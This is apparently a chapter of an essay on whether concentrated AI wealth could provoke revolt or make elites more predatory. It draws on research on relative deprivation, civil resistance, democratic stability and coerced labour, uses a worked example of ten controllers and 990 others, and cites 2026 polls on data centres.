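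Most private-sector workers in the Gulf are foreigners. In Kuwait, they and their families make up most of the roughly 3 million noncitizen residents. They can't vote, and the government can deport them if they strike. These workers already do much of what machines would do for the 990. This is one reason a Gulf ruler can be generous to citizens without needing their labour. But he still needs people to run his ministries and guard his palace, and many of them are citizens with relatives who expect a share.

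## Unrest when incomes rise and the gap widens

People sometimes revolt while their lives are improving, or soon afterwards. So the large gain that everyone else has had in the worked example might not keep them quiet, although oil rulers have mostly kept the peace by giving their citizens money and jobs. Scholars have explained such revolts in several ways.

### Why people might revolt as they get richer

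Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that France had been growing richer for decades before 1789, and that the revolution was strongest around Paris, where life had improved most. He thought people endure a hardship while it seems inevitable but find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it.

In 1962 the political scientist James Davies argued that revolutions tend to occur when a long improvement is followed by a sudden downturn. People have come to expect further gains, so the downturn leaves them with far less than they had counted on. This became known as the J-curve, because a graph of living standards looks like an upside-down J. *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots* (1977) sums it up as "first Tocqueville then Marx". Davies's examples included the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

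Ted Gurr gave a more general account in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He used the term relative deprivation for the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The gap can grow because conditions get worse or because expectations rise, so Davies's downturn is only one possible cause.

*The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares growth to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon too. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some of them cross the line between the lanes. Tolerance for inequality is therefore "like a credit that falls due at a certain date". Unlike Davies's theory, this explanation doesn't require a downturn. Hope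 turns to anger simply because time passes, so rulers may get no warning.

Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how this could happen. In a simplified version, a woman's income stays the same while other people's grows at a steady rate, and her satisfaction changes by

(hope − envy) × growth in other people's income so far

Suppose hope starts with a weight of 0.5 and halves every ten years, while envy keeps a weight of 0.1. Her satisfaction rises for about nine years and then falls, and after 23 years she is less satisfied than she was at the start. Faster growth in the others' incomes makes the rise and fall larger but does not change their timing. Unlike her, the 990 see their own incomes rise, but if those incomes rise only once while the controllers' keep growing, the 990's mood could follow a similar path.

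Some evidence supports the hopeful stage. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's slums, nearly half of residents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw no change. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, usually because they knew or had heard of someone who had found a job. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and its relevance for China* (2018) describes a similar tolerance in China as unlikely to last forever.

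The 990 might never feel this hope. Hirschman and Rothschild expected the tunnel effect to be weak where people think they can't move from one group to the other, where foreigners take most of the new opportunities, or where people attribute success to favouritism rather than luck. If nobody can earn their way into owning the machines, the 990 have no reason to expect that their turn will come. People in countries without an AI industry might be even less patient.

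People can also dislike someone else's gain because it worries them. Hirschman noted that people may expect a newly rich neighbour to gain power too, and to use it in ways that later make them poorer. So the 990 could become restless without envy if they thought their 200 units were at risk.

### From resentment to protest

*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, uses a stricter definition than Gurr's. People count as relatively deprived only if they compare themselves or their group with some standard, judge that they are worse off, and resent this as unfair. Of 860 studies presented as research on relative deprivation, only 210, covering 186,073 people, met the paper's criteria.

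*Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015) reports an average correlation of 0.15 between relative deprivation and collective action, which ranged from signing petitions and joining strikes to rioting. On this scale, 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.23 in the 18 best tests, which used reliable measures and asked about resentment on behalf of a group rather than oneself. If half of a population felt deprived and half protested, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that 62% of the deprived protested, against 38% of the rest.

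The effect is modest, and it may partly run the other way, since protesting can make people resentful. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which caused which. Still, how deprived people felt seems to matter more than how little they earned. In 26 studies that measured both, the average correlation with outcomes of all kinds, including health, was 0.18 for relative deprivation and 0.12 for low income.

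The J-curve has less empirical support. Pettigrew cites a study of collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 that did not find Davies's pattern, and a study of Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985 that found no link between unemployment and political killings. He also criticises Gurr for using national statistics, which can't show what individuals resent. The same criticism applies to these two studies, so they are evidence about economic downturns rather than resentment.

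### Civil wars between richer and poorer groups

Statistics on groups are more useful for studying civil war, because groups do much of the fighting. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) estimates the income of ethnic groups around the world by overlaying maps of where they lived on maps of economic output. It then examines which groups became involved in new civil wars between 1991 and 2005. The table gives the change in the odds that its model implies.

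| Difference between two otherwise similar groups | Odds of a new civil war |
| --- | --- |
| Income half the country's average, instead of close to it | 3.1 times as high |
| Income twice the country's average, instead of close to it | 3.0 times as high |
| Shut out of central government, instead of sharing power | 3.3 times as high |
| Country 2.5 times as rich | 0.44 times as high |

Growth lowers the odds of war and inequality raises them. If a country became 2.5 times as rich while one group fell from the average income to half the new average, that group's odds of war would rise by more than a third. Having no share of power had a separate effect, about as large as that of being poor.

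Rich groups may fight because they are tired of supporting the rest of the country. Slovenes, for example, were among the richest groups in Yugoslavia and left it in 1991. The evidence is stronger for poor groups than for rich ones. All the estimates are rough because the main results rest on only 42 outbreaks of war.

Ordinary measures of inequality can miss this pattern. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that the Gini coefficient misses important kinds of exclusion because it ignores which group people belong to. The results fit the worked example poorly because the controllers are not an ethnic group with its own territory. They would fit better if one region or ethnic group held most of a country's AI wealth.

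### The Arab uprisings

In December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Within two months, protesters had brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Both economies had been growing, Egypt's by about 5% to 7% a year since 2006. But the polling company Gallup found that the share of Egyptians who were "thriving" (rating both their present lives and their prospects highly) had fallen from about 29% in 2005 to 11% in 2010. In Tunisia the share had fallen from about 24% to 14% in two years.

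No theory fits Egypt perfectly. Davies's theory requires growth to reverse, but Egypt's had only slowed. Household surveys also showed fairly low and stable inequality, although such surveys usually miss the very rich.

The tunnel effect comes closest to explaining the unrest, because many people attributed other people's success to connections. World Bank economists later found that 220 firms linked to the Tunisian president's family took about a fifth of all private profits but produced only about 3% of private output. High food prices, police brutality and a shortage of jobs for graduates also mattered, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

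Almost nobody predicted the uprisings. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why revolutions are so surprising. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a small event can reveal far more opposition than anyone expected.

Suppose one of the 990 will protest whatever happens. The second and third will each join if two others are protesting, the fourth needs three, and so on. Only the first person protests. But if the second were slightly braver and needed only one other, she would join, then the third would, and eventually all 990 would be protesting. Because only one person's threshold differs, a poll the day before would have found almost no difference between the two societies.

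### Public reaction to AI wealth in 2026

Americans can criticise AI companies more safely than Egyptians could criticise their president, so polls should be a better guide to what they think. Lichtenberg reported a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten opposed a data centre in their own area. In a Politico poll in July, only 16% thought data centres benefited both their area and the country. The share who believed that data centres raise electricity bills had risen from 43% to nearly 60% in six months. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

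People have acted on these views. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. In July, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres.

None of these polls included a question about whether people mind that others are getting rich. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill thinks it will make her poorer, which is a complaint about an absolute loss. The 990 have no such loss, so the polls are weak evidence of how people would react if AI raised everyone's income. Someone who opposes a building in a survey also would not necessarily march against it.

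Proposals to tax the very rich bear more directly on the question. Unions in California said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures to put a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth before voters in November 2026, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. The signatures show that the proposal has committed supporters, but they don't show whether a majority agrees. The tax would also cover fortunes that have nothing to do with AI. Voters can be more cautious than campaigners expect. In November 2025, the Swiss rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs by 78% to 22%.

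Some AI leaders already treat unrest as a reason to share wealth. In January 2026 Amodei told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour in April, and in May its foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities adjust. Fear may be producing concessions before any revolt, as it did with the British elite in 1832. But most of these are still proposals, and $250 million is less than a dollar per American.

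### What mass protest achieves

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population (35 people in the worked example) took part at its peak.

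In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns succeeded only 8% of the time in that later period. Recent movements have been smaller, averaging 1.3% of the population at their peak, down from 2.7% in the 1990s. They have also relied more on street marches than on strikes, and governments have become better at dividing them. Some recent campaigns may yet succeed, so the decline could be smaller than it looks.

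These figures cover only attempts to change who rules. A campaign for a wealth tax seeks a much smaller change and might succeed more often. Removing a ruler does not guarantee a better one. The Egyptian army took power again in 2013, and Tunisia's elected president suspended parliament in 2021.

Large crowds win partly because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying. When Serbians marched on Belgrade in October 2000 to make Slobodan Milošević accept that he had lost an election, many police ignored orders to use force. Some had friends or relatives in the crowd. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces changed sides, although soldiers may also change sides because they see that a campaign is about to win.

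Soldiers may refuse to suppress an uprising because they have relatives in the crowd or fear ending up on the losing side. Obedient AI systems would have neither reason to refuse, so they could remove this check on rulers. No ruler has yet used a fully automated army against a mass uprising, but Bahrain in 2011 gives some idea of what could happen. Well over 3.5% of the population protested there. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the security forces were mostly Sunni and included many foreign recruits. Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 more troops. Few of these men had ties to the protesters, and the government crushed the protests.

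Automated forces would still need engineers to maintain them and commanders to direct them, and either group could refuse. Developers could also train the systems to reject illegal orders, but whoever controlled the training could later reverse this. A ruler who once needed the loyalty of 100,000 soldiers might need that of only a few hundred technicians, who would be far easier to select, watch and pay well.

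Opponents of data centres have won without any soldiers changing sides, because companies need land, power and permits, and many of the officials who grant permits have to win elections. This bargaining power lets people delay a project or drive it elsewhere, but it gives them no share of what the finished machines earn. It will also shrink once the companies have built all the data centres they need.

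## Whether richer elites have become less predatory

If the 990 lose even the power to block a data centre, how much they keep will depend on how much the controllers want to take. Rich democracies rarely collapse, which is some reason to hope that very rich people want to take less. But some elites became crueller when they found a new source of wealth.

### Rich democracies rarely fall

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) counted how often democracies gave way to dictatorships in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil.

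| Yearly income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy | Democracies that fell | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| 4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Over 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

Argentina was the richest democracy to fall, with an income per person in 1975 of $6,055, or roughly $18,000 in today's money. Richer democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, even though their incomes shrank in 252 of those years.

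Przeworski and Limongi suggest that political groups have less to gain from dictatorship in a rich country. Each group can accept election results and get part of the country's income, or fight for the chance to take all of it. Extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, and a rich country takes longer to rebuild what a fight destroys. They also tested whether education explained the pattern and found that income had a much stronger effect.

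By this reasoning, the controllers should have very little to gain from a seizure. If η = 2, as in some of the earlier calculations about risk, then before AI, taking all output would have raised each controller's income from 2 units to 10 and his utility by 0.4. After AI, it would raise his income from 180 units to 200 and his utility by about 0.0006, roughly 1/700 as much. But if he would lose only a share of his fortune by fighting, that loss matters less to him too, so his choice stays the same. He has a stronger reason to hold back if he might die in the attempt, though he might avoid that risk by sending machines.

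The record also doesn't rule out some risk. If each rich democracy had a 0.4% chance of collapsing each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years. Over a century, a democracy with that yearly risk would have about a one in three chance of collapsing. In 2020 V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates governments, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although it is much richer than Argentina was in 1975.

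Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Income and Democracy*, raised a more basic objection, that the same historical causes may have made some countries both rich and democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but this doesn't show that growth would make Colombia more democratic. When they compared each country with its own past, the link between income and democracy disappeared. They also used past saving rates and trading partners' incomes to isolate growth that democracy probably had not caused, and again found no effect.

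They think countries set out on different paths over the past 500 years, for example when Europeans colonised them, and that some paths led to both wealth and democracy. In a follow-up paper, they found no evidence that income keeps democracies from falling, which contradicts Przeworski and Limongi. By contrast, *Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2005) found that wealth has a larger effect than Przeworski and Limongi thought, because it also helps dictatorships become democracies.

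Rich democracies last, but researchers disagree about whether wealth is the reason. If the reason is institutions that took centuries to develop, a sudden twentyfold rise in output would not strengthen those institutions.

### Elites who bound themselves by rules

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast described how such institutions could develop. Through most of history, they argued, powerful people kept the peace by sharing out privileges, such as the sole right to trade in some product. Each of them held back from fighting because a war would destroy what his privileges earned. A few societies went further, after meeting three conditions:

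1. The law applied equally to all members of the elite.
2. Organisations, including the state itself, could outlive the people who ran them.
3. The government controlled all the armed forces, so no lord had an army of his own.

Elites could then deal safely with strangers, and many found it profitable to turn their privileges into rights for a larger group. In the early United States, for instance, investors usually needed a special act of a state legislature to form a corporation, which favoured people with political connections. By the 1850s, many states let almost anyone form one by filing the right papers.

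These rules first protected members of the elite from one another. Ten controllers who distrusted each other might want reliable courts for the same reason. But they would profit from opening those courts to the other 990 people only if those people were useful to them as partners or customers.

The best time to agree on rules is probably before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be feasible only if work on them starts before AI's most rapid progress begins. Until then, the head of an AI company might still lose, and so has a selfish reason to sign.

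Markets may restrain states in a similar way. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests explain the peace that others credit to democracy. A rich state can buy oil or grain more cheaply than it can conquer the land that produces them. However, Gartzke found that development made neighbours less likely to fight but distant countries more likely to, presumably because rich states can afford to send forces abroad. Allan Dafoe reanalysed the data in 2011, correcting statistical problems, and found that democracy still mattered. Even if Gartzke is right, rich states that have lost interest in taking land may still want to impose their will on other countries.

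### New wealth that made elites harsher

In eastern Europe, serfdom tightened while grain exports made the lords richer. Grain shipments through Danzig, Poland's main port, grew perhaps tenfold between the 1490s and 1618 as western towns bought more. A Polish law of 1520 made peasants work at least one day a week for their lord, and by 1600 many worked three or more. Trade can't be the whole explanation, because Russia, which exported little grain at the time, also tightened serfdom.

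Planters in the American South grew rich on cotton after 1793, when the invention of the cotton gin made it much quicker to remove the seeds. Cotton output rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Slaveholders sold or moved about a million people from older states to the new cotton lands, breaking up many families. The law also became harsher. In 1782 Virginia had made it easier to free slaves, but in 1806 it required newly freed people to leave the state within a year.

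King Leopold II of Belgium was already rich when rubber exports began to grow in the Congo Free State, his personal possession. After the invention of the air-filled tyre in 1888, exports rose from about 100 tons in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. Leopold's officials claimed the forests for the state and stopped people from selling rubber to independent traders. Company agents held women hostage until their husbands delivered enough rubber, and soldiers cut off people's hands to prove they had not wasted bullets. Historians think millions may have died from violence, hunger and disease, but nobody had counted the population beforehand.

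### Why demand for labour can lead to force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a model that fits much of this history:

1. An employer decides how much to spend on force, such as guards, and offers a worker a contract.
2. If she refuses, she suffers the harm he has threatened and then gets whatever life she can find elsewhere, her outside option.
3. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Harder work makes success more likely, and he pays her only when she succeeds.

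Each extra unit of threatened harm lets the employer pay the worker one unit less for a success. This saves him more the more often she succeeds, so an employer who wants more effort also uses more force.

The table shows three cases, assuming that threatening *g* units of harm costs the employer *g*²/2 and that succeeding with probability *a* takes the worker −ln(1 − *a*) − *a* units of effort.

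| Value of a success to the employer | Worker's outside option | Chance of success | Threatened harm | Worker's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | 81% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 2 | 77% | 0.77 | 1.23 |

When the price of her product doubles, the coerced worker works harder and her welfare falls by half, whereas in an ordinary labour market she might have hoped for a raise. If a nearby town then starts taking in runaways, which doubles the value of her outside option, her employer uses less force and her welfare rises by slightly more than the value of that option does.

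A shortage of workers therefore encourages force, as Domar argued, by raising the price of what workers produce. But it also discourages force by improving their opportunities elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the second effect was stronger in western Europe after the Black Death. In eastern Europe, western buyers kept grain valuable, and the towns were too few and weak to offer peasants much escape. The model also implies that a market in slaves makes enslaved people worse off, because it moves them to more productive owners, who use more force. The movement of enslaved people to the cotton lands fits this prediction.

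Force also has limits as a way to get skilled work. In the model, a coerced worker avoids learning skills that would make her more valuable to her employer, because he would respond with more force. This may be one reason forced labour was common in fields and mines but less common in work that had to be done carefully. Even so, the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

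AI that could do all work would remove the motive for forced labour, but the years before that could be more dangerous. Suppose AI eliminates most jobs but makes a few human tasks more valuable, such as repairing equipment that robots can't yet fix. The people who do those tasks would be worth more to their employers and have fewer other jobs to go to, and in the model both changes lead employers to use more force. Laws against forced labour would then be especially important, because they make it less worthwhile for employers.

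### Whether seizure still pays

An elite that doesn't need people's labour may still want their property. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied conquered industrial economies, including western Europe under Nazi Germany and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He found that these economies could be very profitable for a ruthless occupier, because most people kept working when resistance was dangerous. Modern transport and communications also helped small forces control large populations.

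Resistance can still be expensive for an occupier. When French and Belgian troops entered Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect war reparations, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and coal deliveries collapsed for months. The German government called off the resistance that September, partly because paying the strikers was helping to destroy its currency.

In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks argued that conquest had become less profitable among the most advanced economies. Companies now spread the production of a single good across many countries, so a conqueror captures only part of the process. Much of the value also depends on skilled people, who can leave or stop having good ideas. An army that captured Taiwan's chip factories would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers willing to work.

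Automation would weaken the second of these protections, because machines can't strike or emigrate. In the earlier conflict model, when resources were highly decisive (*m* = 2), the controllers gained by fighting only if it destroyed less than 8.9% of output. They would therefore lose by a seizure if workers' refusal to cooperate destroyed 20% of output, but they might gain if the captured machines worked just as well for them.

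The first protection would last longer, because a captured data centre would still need spare parts from abroad until machines could make everything in one place. Owners could also design their systems to shut down or erase themselves when someone seized them. They would have good reason to, because their machines would be the most valuable thing for an army or a rival to take.

### Three explanations of past restraint

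Elites may have held back from preying on others because they had enough, because their values had changed, or because they needed willing workers, soldiers and taxpayers. All three can produce the same behaviour while people's work is valuable, but only the third gives a reason to expect less restraint once AI ends that need.

| Why elites held back | What happens when they no longer need people |
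| --- | --- |
| They were satisfied | Restraint lasts, and may grow as they get richer |
| Their values had changed | Restraint lasts as long as people with those values stay in charge |
| They needed willing people | Restraint fades |

The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Leopold and the cotton planters, who were already rich and wanted more. Great wealth may satisfy someone who wants comfort, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who wants to be richer or more powerful than his rivals.

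Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is good evidence that values matter. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that it cost nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years. But most of the planters who profited from slavery in Britain's colonies did not change their minds. People who thought slavery was wrong had enough political power to overrule them. The example is therefore little reassurance if the controllers are the only people with power.

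There is also evidence that elites make concessions when they need other people. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, after the country had entered the First World War. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies taxed the rich much more heavily than others. They argue that people thought it unfair for the rich to profit while poorer men fought. So values mattered here too, but governments had a strong reason to respond because they needed soldiers. British elites likewise extended the vote because they feared revolt.

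Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much restraint the controllers might show if they no longer needed everyone else, since most recipients cannot vote in the donor country or threaten it. Rich OECD donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in 2024. At that rate, the controllers would give everyone else about 6 of their 1,800 units, far less than the 80 that the 990 had between them before AI. The controllers might be more generous to their neighbours than governments are to foreigners. But some aid serves the donor's own interests, so generosity alone might produce less.

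### Would perfectly secure rulers be kinder?

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports a more hopeful argument, that autocrats imprison critics and censor newspapers partly because they fear losing power. If AI guaranteed a ruler's hold on power, he would no longer have a rational reason to do this. He would gain nothing from torture, and in a very rich society he could let everyone live well while giving up little himself.

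80,000 Hours finds this argument plausible but not especially compelling. A secure ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism, and people who seize power may be more likely than most to do so. Even a well-meaning ruler would have no selfish reason to keep serving other people when their interests became inconvenient.

A ruler with less reason to hurt people may also have no reason to help them. If he feels secure, he might leave his critics alone but ignore people who lost their homes because he wanted the land. AI systems might carry on his policies after his death, so the effects of his care or cruelty could last a long time.

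Rulers may also feel less safe than they are. By 1937 Joseph Stalin faced no organised opposition, yet his police shot about 680,000 people in two years. AI might protect a ruler from popular revolt but leave him afraid of the few people who could turn it against him, and he might spy on everyone to find them.
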